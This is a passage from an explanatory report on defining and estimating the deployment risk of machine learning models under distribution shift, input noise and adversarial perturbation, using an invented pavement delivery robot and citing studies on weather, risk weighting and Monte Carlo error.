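# Defining and estimating the deployment risk of machine learning models under distribution shift and input noise

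## Loss, risk and the gap between testing and use

Deployment risk is the average loss that a machine learning model will cause in use, across the inputs it will receive and the accidental or deliberate disturbances that alter them. The idea belongs to statistical decision theory, which judges a procedure by the consequences of acting on it. Abraham Wald framed classification this way in 1939, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht. Nobody can observe deployment risk in advance, so developers infer it from the model's results on examples, and most of the difficulty lies in that inference.

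A machine learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. During training, an algorithm adjusts the program's numerical parameters until its outputs fit the examples. The result is a function f that takes an input x, such as a photograph, a recording or a paragraph of text, and returns an output f(x). The correct label, y, is the answer that the output should match. People usually supply the labels for training and testing.

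The example in this section is a small robot that delivers parcels along city pavements in clear weather, rain and fog. Its camera takes several frames a second, and a trained pedestrian detector reports whether each frame shows a person in the robot's path. If it reports a person, the robot stops. The example uses only this yes or no output, although real detectors draw a box around every object and give it a confidence score. All figures for the robot are invented, unlike those for named studies.

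### Loss and expected loss

A loss function assigns a number to each pair of output and correct label, with higher numbers for worse outputs. The simplest one gives 0 to a right answer and 1 to a wrong one. Its average is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus that. This loss is a poor choice for the robot because it treats all errors alike. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, point out that a false alarm may cause an unnecessary slowdown, while a missed pedestrian can cause a collision. They add that a miss leaves no trace at run time, so an operator cannot simply count misses from the logs. The robot example therefore uses a loss of 1 for a false alarm and 50 for a miss.

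Those two losses determine how cautious the detector should be. Suppose a frame shows a person in the path with probability p. Reporting a person has an expected loss of 1 − p, because that is the probability of a false alarm. Reporting a clear path has an expected loss of 50p. The first is smaller when p exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. With equal losses the cut-off would be 50%, and the robot would drive on towards a shape that had a 40% chance of being a person. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* derives the rule for any set of losses, and Taylor and colleagues use the same one for car cameras. They keep a detection if its probability of being real is at least 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the number of false alarms the user accepts to avoid one miss.

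Averaging the loss requires knowing how often each situation occurs. A probability distribution describes this by assigning probabilities to the possible pairs of input and label, so that an empty pavement in daylight gets a high probability and a child in fog a low one. The expectation of a quantity is its average under such a distribution, calculated by multiplying each value by its probability and adding the products. Suppose that on clear days detector A misses a person in 0.2% of all frames and raises a false alarm in 3%. Its expected loss per frame is 0.002 × 50 + 0.03 × 1 = 0.13. Detector B misses a person in 0.4% of frames and raises a false alarm in 1%, so its expected loss is 0.21. B's expected loss is more than 50% higher than A's, even though B makes fewer than half as many mistakes.

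Statisticians call the expected loss the risk. In symbols,

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}[L(f(X), Y)],$$

where L is the loss function, the capital letters X and Y stand for an input and label picked at random from the distribution, and 𝔼 denotes the expectation. The definition that Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*, carried over to machine learning comes from James Berger's 1985 textbook on decision theory. The trained model takes the place of Berger's decision procedure, and a second average, over input noise, joins the one over inputs. They are also particular about the loss. A pedestrian whom the model misses on ground that it otherwise classifies as drivable should count for more than one missed elsewhere, and a tally of wrong pixels does not capture that.

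*Statistical decision problems*, a set of lecture notes by Hoff (2013), gives two reasons for using the average loss rather than the median or some bad-case percentile. The first is that the expectation corresponds to the long-run average, or total, loss under repeated use. This suits a robot that processes thousands of frames an hour. The median would be useless here, because a detector that misses every pedestrian has a median loss of zero if people appear in fewer than half the frames and false alarms are rare. The second reason is a theorem that anyone whose preferences among gambles are consistent and satisfy two further axioms is in effect minimising the expectation of some loss function.

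People dispute the axioms. One implies, as Hoff notes, that aversion to uncertainty is irrational, and critics have attacked it for that. The other rules out any outcome being infinitely worse than another, so anyone who thinks no number of needless stops could be as bad as one death will reject it. A risk estimate can be no better than the loss function it uses, and the theorem guarantees only that some loss function exists. It doesn't determine whether the loss for a missed pedestrian should be 50 or 5,000.

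### Test error as an estimate of risk

The formula for R(f) needs the distribution, and nobody has it. What developers have is a test set: n inputs with correct labels that they kept out of training. They run the model on these and average the loss,

$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f(x_i), y_i).$$

This is the test error. With the 0-or-1 loss it is one minus the accuracy that a benchmark reports.

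*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists three conditions that together are sufficient for the test error to estimate the risk: the test data are independent of the model, which rules out training on them; they are drawn independently from the same distribution (i.i.d.); and there are enough of them for the average loss to stabilize. Weaker versions of each condition are sometimes enough, but the margin of error is then wider.

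The i.i.d. condition is the hardest of the three to satisfy for the robot. Each frame from an afternoon's drive nearly repeats the one before, so ten thousand frames may provide only about as much evidence as a few hundred independent encounters. The requirement that samples be identically distributed is a bigger problem. The three conditions support conclusions only about the population the test data came from, and more data from the same source cannot show whether the robot will meet that same population in use. Freiesleben and Zezulka say that the i.i.d. assumption cannot be tested directly; it serves as a guideline for collecting data and limits the population for which the estimates hold.

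Nickel (2024), in *No Free Delivery Service*, argues that testing on held-out data infers a model's error in use rather than measuring it. If the developers control the collection and sample from the target distribution, the inference needs no further assumptions. This no longer holds when collection is passive, meaning that the developers take whatever data an existing process yields. For example, a film service learns its users' opinions mostly about films it has already recommended to them. Nickel proves that for a class of such systems, in which a few items attract most of the data, no estimator can validate a model across most of the domain without strong assumptions. The theorem covers recommendation and question answering, and does not clearly extend to robots on pavements. But a company that tests its robot on footage from its own pilot routes is also collecting data passively, since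 someone chose those streets, probably because they were easy.

In 2019 Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of web photographs that was for years the main benchmark for image classification, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the two sets were put together. Years of tuning to the old test set are a less likely explanation, because the gap was smaller for newer and more accurate models, which should have benefited most from such tuning. If two attempts to sample the same distribution can differ by that much, a test set that nobody matched to the conditions of use deserves much less trust.

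### How the inputs in use differ

Test error can misestimate deployment risk when the inputs in deployment come from a different distribution than the test data, when noise corrupts them, or when someone deliberately alters them.

The most familiar reason a model does worse in use than in testing is that its inputs change, as when a detector tested in summer is used in November. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors only on clear daytime street scenes and tested them on real pictures taken in fog, rain, snow and at night. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms. At detecting people, the detector YOLO11m scored 0.64 in clear weather, 0.57 in fog, 0.49 in rain and 0.42 at night. The clear and adverse pictures came from two different collections, so differences in cameras and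 streets may explain some of the drop.

Averages can hide such a drop. YOLO11m's average score over all four object classes (cars, buses, trucks and people) was marginally higher in fog than in clear weather because its scores for buses and trucks rose, though the fog images contained only 23 buses. Its score for people, the class that matters for a pavement robot, fell by about 10%.

The invented detectors show what a change of inputs does to a risk figure. Suppose that both get worse in bad weather, A much more than B:

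| Weather | Share of frames in use | Average loss, detector A | Average loss, detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 70% | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Rain | 25% | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Fog | 5% | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| All frames in use | 100% | 0.236 | 0.222 |

Detector A has a risk of 0.13 when tested on clear days. In use, its risk is 0.236, nearly twice as high, and B becomes the slightly better detector.

Input noise, or a perturbation, is a change that occurs between the scene and the image the model receives, such as one caused by a drop of water on the lens, vibration or a failing sensor. The scene itself may be ordinary. *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026) describes a small outdoor test with a vehicle camera in which the pedestrian detection rate was 100% without rain and 8.3% in rain. An air-pressure device raised the rate in rain to 41.6%. These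 figures come from one experiment, averaged over ten-second intervals, and should not serve as a general estimate of the effect of rain, but they show how far detection can fall while the pedestrian stays the same. Rain can cause both distribution shift and input noise, because it changes the street, with its umbrellas and reflections, and also wets the lens. Anyone estimating the risk therefore has to take care not to count rain twice.

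Deliberate alteration requires a person with a motive, such as someone who walks in front of the robot for fun in a jacket printed with a pattern computed to make detectors miss the wearer. Schwerdtner and colleagues use "adversarial" only for perturbations crafted to drive the model's output as far as possible from how a human would interpret the same input; ordinary corruption is not tailored to the model. They give the example of a car in a city with regular fog and rain and a 0.1% chance that an attacker has tampered with a street sign. The attacker does not need access to the car's model, because a pattern that fools one network often fools another trained for a similar task. One can include such an attack in an average, as they do, or consider only the worst an attacker could achieve, which gives a different quantity called adversarial risk.

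### Comparing models, approving release, setting limits

The company behind the robot might want a risk estimate to choose between detectors A and B, to decide whether the robot may go out at all, or to set the conditions under which it must stay in. How precise the estimate must be depends on which decision the company is making.

To compare two detectors, we only need to know which has the lower risk. If both run on the same frames, a batch with unusually many foggy ones raises the loss of both, so part of the error cancels. Rankings also hold up better than absolute scores when the data change. On the rebuilt ImageNet, every model's score fell but the ranking held, and Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that claims about rankings are better supported than claims about error rates. However, the original and rebuilt ImageNet contain much the same kind of photograph. In the study by Mahin and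 colleagues, the detector YOLOv8n beat Faster R-CNN in clear weather, 0.60 to 0.56, but lost to it on average in bad weather, 0.44 to 0.45. YOLOv8n certainly lost its four-point lead, although Faster R-CNN's lead in bad weather is small and might not hold if the models were retrained.

Comparing many candidates takes more data. For k models chosen without looking at the n test points, the estimates have an error of order √(log k / n), according to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019). Ignoring constants, with 10,000 test points and a loss between 0 and 1, that is about 0.015 for ten models and 0.026 for a thousand. If the developers use the test results to build the next model, the error can grow to order √(k/n), which is about 0.32 for a thousand models and too large for the test to be useful. Errors in practice up to 2019 were smaller than this worst case because, according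 to the paper, the models people compare tend to resemble one another.

The decision to release a model depends on its absolute risk, because the better of two models may still be unsafe. The closer the estimated risk is to the tolerated limit, the more precise the estimate must be. If the company tolerates a loss of 0.30 per frame, an estimate of 0.236 that may be off by 0.05 is good enough. With a limit of 0.24, the error would have to be below 0.004. Bias from unrepresentative test data also counts in full, whereas in a comparison, bias that affects both models equally cancels out. Freiesleben and Zezulka add non-statistical conditions for a rule for acting on a score: it should reflect what is actually at stake, be fair across subgroups and have no harmful effects on the wider system.

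Limits of use require the most data, because each condition needs its own estimate. If 5% of frames are foggy, a representative sample of 10,000 contains about 500 from fog, and the standard error of the fog estimate is about 4.5 times that of the overall estimate, even if the loss varies no more in fog than elsewhere. The overall estimate cannot replace the one for fog. Taylor and colleagues gave a detector a budget of 20% missed objects. With one confidence threshold for all weathers, it missed 25.1% in fog. With a threshold fitted to each kind of weather, it missed between 18.8% and 19.4% in all of them, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per picture. After dark, a threshold fitted on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects, and getting back within the budget meant accepting 43 to 117 false alarms per picture. A robot that stopped for every false alarm would be unusable at that rate, so it is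 sensible to limit that detector to daylight.

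## Deployment risk as an average over inputs and noise

Unfamiliar weather, a wet lens and a tampered street sign can all raise the loss in use, and a single average can cover them if each gets a probability. Schwerdtner and colleagues define the risk of deploying a classifier f as

$$\rho(f) = \int_X \int_N L(f(x+\delta))\, d\mathbb{P}_x(\delta)\, d\mathbb{P}(x).$$

In the formula, the input x is an unperturbed picture, and δ is a perturbation, here an array of numbers added to the pixel values. The model outputs f(x + δ), and L converts that output into a loss. The inner integral holds x fixed and averages this loss over perturbations drawn from the noise distribution ℙₓ. The outer integral averages the result over inputs drawn from the input distribution ℙ. The loss also depends on the correct label, which the paper omits from the formula for brevity.

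Suppose a frame shows a person in the delivery robot's path. The lens is clean 90% of the time, and the detector then finds her. The other 10% of the time there is a drop on the lens, which makes the detector miss her in three out of ten positions. With a loss of 50 for a miss, the inner average for this frame is 0.1 × 0.3 × 50 = 1.5. An empty frame might have an inner average of 0.02 because of occasional false alarms. If 4% of frames contain a person like this one and the rest are empty, the outer average is 0.04 × 1.5 + 0.96 × 0.02, or about 0.08.

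The subscript in ℙₓ shows that the noise distribution can depend on the input. For example, drops on the lens are more common in rainy streets. In an attack, the noise can also depend on the model. Adversarial risk is the special case in which ℙₓ puts all its probability on the most damaging perturbation allowed. Some models behave randomly, for example as a defence against attacks, and Schwerdtner and colleagues add a third integral to average over that randomness.

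The loss should rate the consequences of the model's output, which is simple if the output directly stops the robot. If the detector only informs a planning program that also uses other sensors, the developers can either model the planner or include its effects in the loss. Schwerdtner and colleagues prefer the second option because it keeps the evaluation simpler, but it makes the loss for a miss depend on the rest of the robot. Adding a second sensor that catches half of the detector's misses would roughly halve that loss, making the old risk figure out of date even though the detector had not changed.

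### Severity, likelihood and two simpler measures

Safety engineers in other fields use much the same idea. *Normalized risk-based evaluation of machine learning–based classification models* (Wiggerthale, Haimerl and Reich, 2026) starts from ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, which defines risk as the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. The double integral adds up such products over all inputs and noise. When data are scarce, the standard's accompanying guidance lets experts sort likelihood and severity into levels, often a factor of ten apart.

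Risk assessments for cars often use coarser grades. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) rates a detection failure after a shift in the data as high in impact and, because such inputs are rare, medium in feasibility, which gives a high risk. Such grades help identify which hazards need work before test results are available, but they are little help in choosing between two detectors that are both rated "high".

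Research on robustness has more often measured distance. The usual definition, according to Schwerdtner and colleagues, takes the smallest perturbation r that makes the model wrong and averages its size over the inputs:

$$\rho_1(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\min_{r} \lVert r \rVert_2 \ \text{ such that } f(x+r) \text{ is wrong}\right].$$

The size ‖r‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The result is the mean distance to the decision boundary, where the model's answer switches from right to wrong.

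Mean distance to the boundary ignores how likely a failure is and how severe it would be. Suppose one detector fails at a distance of 2, but only for a speckle pattern that no weather or faulty sensor ever produces. Another fails only at a distance of 5, when the picture is uniformly darker, as happens every evening. The second detector looks more robust by mean distance but will miss far more people. The measure also treats mistaking a person for a cyclist, which would stop the robot anyway, the same as mistaking a person for empty pavement. Distance to the boundary is still useful for studying how a network works, but I would not rely on it to approve a release.

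### Scenarios and their weights

Nobody can write down the input and noise distributions for a whole town. Schwerdtner and colleagues therefore split them into scenarios, each of which pairs one class of inputs with one kind of noise. They estimate the risk ρᵢ in each scenario by averaging the loss over random draws, and combine the results with weights αᵢ that add up to one:

$$\hat\rho = \sum_i \alpha_i \hat\rho_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1.$$

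Suppose the robot works in a fairly dry town. For now, we count only missed people, so the loss is 1 for a frame with a miss and 0 for any other frame.

| Scenario | Share of frames (weight) | Frames with a missed person | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 0.2% | 0.18% |
| Rain | 9% | 1% | 0.09% |
| Fog | 1% | 10% | 0.10% |
| All frames | 100% | | 0.37% |

The detector misses a person in 0.37% of frames. At a loss of 50 per miss, that adds 0.185 to the average loss per frame. The 1% of frames with fog account for 27% of the misses. If the company moves the robot to a coastal town with 5% fog, 9% rain and 86% clear weather, the same detector's miss rate roughly doubles to 0.76%.

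Schwerdtner and colleagues call the risk in a single scenario a key risk indicator. Here the three indicators are 0.2%, 1% and 10%. They are often more useful to developers than the total risk because they show which scenarios are riskiest. If a model misses pedestrians in pictures with rain-like noise, the developers can check whether the training set had too few such pictures or whether this type of network performs badly in rain.

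Running the model is the expensive part of the calculation, so Schwerdtner and colleagues store every loss in a table:

$$R_{i,j,k,\ell} = L_i(f(x_j + \delta_{k,\ell})).$$

Here i is the loss function, j the picture, k the kind of noise and ℓ the random draw of that noise. With 5,000 pictures, 12 kinds of noise and 20 draws of each, the developers run the model 1.2 million times. They can then calculate the risk for the coastal town by reweighting the stored losses, without running the model again. Adding a thirteenth kind of noise takes another 100,000 runs, and the old entries stay valid. The table for attacks has one dimension fewer, because an attacker usually computes each perturbation for one particular picture.

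The table has to be refilled for every new version of the model. Because it contains only losses, a team that later wants a different loss function must also rerun the model, unless it kept the outputs. New weights cannot correct for differences within a scenario either. If the fog on the coast is thicker than the fog in the test pictures, for example, the 10% is wrong.

The weights must also describe combinations. It is tempting to estimate the share of wet streets and the share of wet lenses separately and multiply them, which is correct only if the two are independent. Suppose 10% of frames show wet streets and 6% come through a wet lens:

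| Street and lens | Missed person | Weight if independent | Weight if they occur together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry street, dry lens | 0.2% | 84.6% | 89% |
| Dry street, wet lens | 1% | 5.4% | 1% |
| Wet street, dry lens | 0.6% | 9.4% | 5% |
| Wet street, wet lens | 5% | 0.6% | 5% |
| Total risk | | 0.31% | 0.47% |

Each condition has the same overall frequency under both sets of weights. The true risk is about 50% higher than the risk calculated by multiplying these frequencies, because the worst conditions occur together.

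A similar mistake arises when the mix of correct labels in the test set differs from the mix in deployment. Wiggerthale and colleagues point out that developers often balance their data between classes, whereas a disease may affect well under 1% of the people screened. Suppose half of the robot's test frames contain a person, compared with 4% of frames on the street. The detector misses 5% of the people and raises a false alarm in 1% of the empty frames. If a miss has a loss of 50 and a false alarm has a loss of 1, the average loss is 1.255 on the test set but 0.11 with the street's proportions.

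Attacks also need a weight in the sum. In *RMF*, a framework for measuring the security of autonomous vehicles, Schröder and Breier (2024) found that they could not express an attacker's effort as a single risk value, and they report four values for readers to interpret separately. The effort an attack requires affects the weighted sum only through the probability that someone makes that effort, which is much harder to estimate than the frequency of fog.

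### When some misses are worse than others

So far every missed person has counted the same, but the choice of model for a car can depend on how much more a miss on the road counts than one on the pavement. Suppose two models process the same pictures. Model P misses 10 people on the road and 40 on the pavement, and model Q misses 5 on the road and 70 on the pavement. P has fewer misses, 50 to Q's 75. But if a miss on the road has a loss of 20 and one on the pavement a loss of 1, Q has the lower total loss, 170 to P's 240. Q has the lower total whenever the loss for a miss on the road is more than six times the loss for one on the pavement.

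Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, looked for such reversals among real detectors. They ran nine of them on 150 driving sequences, each 20 seconds long, and considered only the detection of other cars. Each car gets three scores between 0 and 1: for how near it is, how near it will pass if both vehicles keep their speed and direction, and how soon. The scores fall to zero at limits the user chooses. The combined weight is

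$$\kappa = 1 - (1-\kappa_d)(1-\kappa_r)(1-\kappa_t),$$

so one high score is enough to make a car important. With limits of 20 metres, 20 metres and 8 seconds, a car 10 metres away that will pass within 5 metres in 4 seconds has a weight of 0.996. One that is 18 metres away and leaving has a weight of 0.19.

They then compared the ranking by average precision, the standard score for detectors, with the ranking after weighting. Across 1,500 combinations of limits, the ranking changed in 567 when a detection had to lie within half a metre of the real car, and in 1,425 when the tolerance was four metres. The detector with the best ordinary score often lost its lead, but the margins were small. In one of the combinations that changed the ranking most, it led by 0.722 to 0.717 before weighting and trailed by 0.7895 to 0.7903 afterwards. At the half-metre tolerance, the two weakest detectors, which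 used only cameras, always stayed at the bottom. Weighting by danger therefore seems to matter mainly for choosing among good candidates. The weights measure how relevant a car is to the driving task, not how much harm a collision would do, so they are not losses as this report defines them.

*EPSM* (2025) combines how critical an object is to the driving situation with how severe a collision would be, so a pedestrian crossing in front of the car counts but a vehicle driving away 50 metres behind it does not. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a scene in which a detector found five of nine objects and raised no false alarm. One of the missed objects was a cyclist in danger of a fatal collision, so the scene's safety score is 0. This score is a sensible alarm for a single scene, but it would be a poor loss function because it cannot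 fall below 0, and missing three such cyclists would score the same as missing one.

The direction of an error can matter as much as its size. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022), which studies how perception errors affect control, uses the example of a pendulum that a controller must keep upright. When the true angle is 0.2, an estimate of 0.4 is less risky than an estimate of 0, although both are off by the same amount. Similarly, if the robot judges a pedestrian to be a metre closer than she is, it will usually lose a little time, but if it judges her to be a metre further away, it could collide with her. A loss based on squared error penalises both errors equally.

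Medical classifiers that distinguish several diseases also make errors of unequal severity. Haimerl and Reich (2025), in *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices*, built expected risk and cost into performance scores and examined how the results vary with the ratio of the risks. Wiggerthale and colleagues extended the approach from two classes to many and tried it on chest X-rays. They use a cost matrix, which gives a loss for each pair of true class and predicted class. For an object detector, the loss could be 2 for classifying a person as a cyclist and 50 for classifying a person as empty pavement.

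### The test on 20 image classifiers

Schwerdtner and colleagues tried their method on 20 residual networks, a common type of image classifier, with 72 or 114 layers. Each network sorts the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes. The networks differed mainly in how their developers had tried to make them robust. For example, the developers trained some on images with added random noise or on adversarial images, and others with a different training loss.

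The perturbations came in four families. Sensor faults included changes in brightness and contrast, shadows, and rotations. Random noise was Gaussian, uniform or "salt and pepper", which turns scattered pixels black or white. For weather, the team laid randomly generated rain or fog over the pictures. Three published algorithms produced the adversarial perturbations. The team averaged the results within each family, then took a plain average over all the indicators to get a final risk for each network.

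The separate indicators were more informative than that final number. Training on noisy and otherwise altered images, or on adversarial ones, made networks more robust to random and adversarial noise by similar amounts. A training loss called guided complement entropy helped considerably against adversarial noise but left networks about as vulnerable to the other families. Someone who saw only the average could have wrongly concluded that a network trained with this loss was safer in general.

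How much the gain matters depends on the weights, which the study did not take from any real environment. If each family has a weight of a quarter, adversarial pictures are 250 times as common as in the paper's own example of a 0.1% chance of tampering. If a new training loss halved the adversarial indicator from 0.8 to 0.4 and changed nothing else, the final risk would fall by 0.1 with equal weights and by 0.0004 with an adversarial weight of 0.1%. Schwerdtner and colleagues say that users could choose weights to match real frequencies. They list realistic losses and distributions as remaining work, so their final ranking is best read as a demonstration of the calculation.

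A second limitation is the study's loss, which is 1 if the perturbation changes the network's predicted class and 0 if it doesn't, whether or not the original prediction was right. A network that answered "cat" to every picture would therefore have a risk of zero, while noise that corrects a mistake adds to the risk. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, distinguish this "prediction change" definition from definitions that compare the new answer with a correct label. The two kinds of definition agree when the original prediction is right and the perturbation doesn't change the correct label.

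Without those conditions, a rate of class changes only bounds the error rate. If a network is wrong on 10% of clean pictures and noise changes 10% of its answers, its error rate under noise can be anything from 0% to 20%. Counting changes requires no labels, so a company could do it with any footage it has. But CIFAR-10 comes with labels, so the study could have counted errors.

To show that ordinary robustness tests fit the definition, Schwerdtner and colleagues give an indicator loss, but the printed formula has an equals sign where it should have a "not equal" sign. As printed, the loss is 1 when the prediction matches the correct class, so its average is the accuracy, and choosing the network with the lowest "risk" would select the least accurate one. The class-change loss in the case study is a separate formula and does not have this problem.

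### Rain counted twice

The definition treats x as the input before noise, but a recorded image already contains noise from the camera and the weather. Suppose 10% of the robot's footage shows rain, the same share as in deployment, and the developers add artificial rain to a random tenth of all frames. Then 19% of frames contain rain, including 1% that contain it twice. With miss rates of 0.2% in clear weather, 1% in rain and 3% in doubled rain, the estimate is 0.37%, about a third higher than the correct figure of 0.28%.

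One way to avoid counting bad weather twice is to start with only clear pictures and add bad weather through the noise distribution. Assion, Gressner and colleagues (2024) built a dataset that suits this approach, *A-BDD*. They kept 1,820 fair-weather daytime pictures from about 8,000 street scenes and made 35 altered versions of each, covering seven kinds of weather or lighting at five strengths. They do not give double counting as their reason, and they left out night pictures because their methods were not designed for them. The other way is to keep all the footage and add only disturbances that it lacks, such as a cracked lens.

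Assion and colleagues provide some versions with rain streaks, some with puddles and some with wet streets, the strongest of which also have drops on the lens. A team could treat puddles as part of the input and drops as noise, or treat both as noise. The total risk is the same either way, as long as the team counts each effect once and weights each combination by its real frequency. The individual indicators change, however, so two companies that separate input from noise differently cannot compare their indicators.

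### Noise that hides the answer

If fog completely hides a person, the correct label for the picture may no longer be "person". Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, argue that a model should not be penalized when a perturbation changes the true label. In their examples, an attacker changes what a picture shows by altering 4.5% of its pixels. Their definition counts a perturbation against the model only if a reference classifier, such as human vision, gives the same answer before and after. Diochnos and colleagues reach a related conclusion by comparing the model's answer with the correct label of the altered input. Under that definition a perfect classifier has no adversarial risk, whereas comparing its answer with the label of the original input can give it a large one.

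Both definitions are fair ways to judge a model, but for deployment risk the label should describe the scene before the noise, because the harm depends on what was there. If the robot hits the person in the fog, the collision is no less serious because nobody could have seen her. Similarly, if a smudge turns a handwritten 3 on a cheque into an 8, a bank that reads 8 pays the wrong amount, even though any human would have read it that way. No classifier can remove all of the resulting risk, and reducing the remainder takes a different sensor or a limit on where the robot may go.

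A model can still respond sensibly to a picture that contains no information. When mud covers the whole lens, the probability that someone is in the path is the usual 4%. That exceeds the cut-off of 1/51 (about 2%) set by the losses of 50 and 1, so the best answer is "person", and the robot stops. If people appeared in only 1% of frames, the same losses would make it best for the robot to keep going, even though it couldn't see. Most people would conclude that 50 is too low a loss for hitting someone, and I think they would be right.

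Developers who make artificial test pictures need to decide when they can keep the old labels. Assion and colleagues kept theirs because most of their effects do not significantly alter or obscure objects. The old labels remain correct for measuring harm, even in dense fog, but someone would have to recheck the foggiest pictures to measure how well the model uses the information visible in a picture.

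### Perturbations that are not additions

Many disturbances do not act like a layer laid over the picture, even though the expression x + δ suggests one. The artificial rain in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) adds streaks and drops, but it also removes 60% of the colour saturation, darkens and blurs the picture, and shuffles pixels within a radius of four. The fog of Assion and colleagues gets thicker with distance, so it affects distant objects more.

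One can always subtract the old picture from the new one and call the difference δ. But this δ belongs to that picture alone. The array that rotates one photograph by ten degrees would leave ghostly outlines on another. It is clearer to replace the addition with a transformation t, drawn at random from a distribution Tₓ that may depend on the input, and to write the correct label y explicitly:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T_x}\, L(f(t(x)), y).$$

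If noise is defined as a transformation t of the input x, additive noise is the case t(x) = x + δ. This definition also covers the rotations that Schwerdtner and colleagues used in their test. The transformation can delete or replace parts of the input too, which matters for text, where a typing error may drop a letter and there are no pixel values to add noise to.

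## Monte Carlo estimation and its error

A Monte Carlo estimate is an average over random draws. For deployment risk, developers calculate it in four steps:

1. Draw $n_x$ inputs at random from the input distribution, with their correct labels.
2. Draw $n_d$ perturbations from the noise distribution for each input.
3. Run the model on every perturbed input and calculate the loss.
4. Average the $n_x \times n_d$ losses.

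If the draws come from the two distributions, the estimate is right on average, but any single estimate will be off by some amount. The standard error, which is the square root of the estimate's variance, measures the typical size of that error. How fast it shrinks with more computation depends on a detail of step 2.

### Fresh noise or reused noise

Suppose the company simulates drops on the robot's lens, ten patterns per frame, and counts a loss of 1 whenever the detector misses a person. It can draw ten new patterns for every frame, or draw ten patterns once and reuse them on all 10,000 frames. Both estimates are right on average. But if one of the ten reused patterns has a large drop in the middle, it raises the loss in all the frames where people walk there, and adding frames doesn't reduce this error.

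To calculate the effect, split the loss for frame x under pattern δ into four parts:

$$L(x,\delta) = \mu + a(x) + b(\delta) + c(x,\delta).$$

Here μ is the risk. The term a(x) is the loss for frame x, averaged over all patterns, minus μ. It is high for a frame with a person in dark clothes, for example. Similarly, b(δ) is the loss for pattern δ, averaged over all frames, minus μ. The remainder, c(x, δ), is high when, for example, a small drop covers a distant person. The variances of a, b and c are $V_x$, $V_d$ and $V_{xd}$. Each term averages to zero, and c does so even with the frame or the pattern held fixed, so the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add. The split assumes that all frames share one noise distribution.

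With fresh noise, the estimate averages a over $n_x$ frames, and b and c over $n_x n_d$ separate patterns:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{fresh}} = \frac{V_x}{n_x} + \frac{V_d + V_{xd}}{n_x n_d}.$$

With reused noise, b takes only $n_d$ different values, however many frames there are:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{reused}} = \frac{V_x}{n_x} + \frac{V_d}{n_d} + \frac{V_{xd}}{n_x n_d}.$$

If $V_x$ = 0.010, $V_d$ = 0.001 and $V_{xd}$ = 0.020, they add up to 0.031, the variance of a 0-or-1 loss with an average of 3.2%. With 10,000 frames and ten patterns, both designs take 100,000 runs of the model, but the variance of the estimate is 0.00000121 for fresh noise and 0.0001012 for reused noise. The standard errors are about 0.0011 and 0.010, so the company would know the miss rate to within roughly 0.2 percentage points with fresh noise and 2 points with reused noise.

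| Frames | Patterns per frame | Model runs | Standard error, fresh noise | Standard error, reused noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 100,000 | 0.0011 | 0.010 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 | 0.0006 | 0.032 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0033 |

With fresh noise, adding frames always reduces the error, but adding patterns per frame helps only until $(V_d + V_{xd})/n_d$ is small compared with $V_x$. One pattern per frame would be best if frames cost nothing. Because correctly labelled frames do have a cost, the best number of patterns per frame for a fixed budget is the square root of the product of $(V_d + V_{xd})/V_x$ and the ratio of the cost of a labelled frame to the cost of a run. If a label costs as much as 100 runs, the best number is 14 or 15. With reused noise, adding frames barely reduces the error here, and the company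 should add patterns until it has about 1,000, when $V_d/n_d$ is about as small as $V_x/n_x$.

The loss table of Schwerdtner and colleagues reuses the same noise draws for every picture, since its perturbations have no index for the picture. With 20 draws and the variances above, the standard error cannot fall below 0.007, even with a million pictures. How much this matters depends on the noise. For random speckle, $V_d$ is probably tiny, because one draw is about as harmful as another. It could be much larger for random changes in brightness, because one draw may be harmless while another blacks out every picture. Giving each picture its own draws would not make the table larger, so reuse is worth the added error mainly when perturbations are hard to produce, as with real drops photographed on glass.

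Losses that share a noise pattern are not independent, and treating all 100,000 as if they were gives a standard error of 0.00056, which is 18 times too small. A safer estimate of the squared standard error is the variance of the ten pattern averages divided by ten, plus the variance of the frame averages divided by the number of frames. This sum tends to overestimate the error slightly because it counts the small interaction between pattern and frame twice. With only ten patterns, the estimate of how much patterns differ is still rough.

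Researchers who test language models use the same arithmetic when they run every test item under every prompt. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) analyzes every combination of person, model, prompt template and answer format, and divides each part of the variance by the number of conditions it is averaged over. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), averaging over more prompt wrappers made a measurement more reliable, but averaging over more items did not. The 36 wrappers were all the combinations of two sets of six. Treating them as independent draws would have given a reliability of 0.629 on a scale from 0 to 1, instead of the correct 0.257.

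### Models that vary their answers

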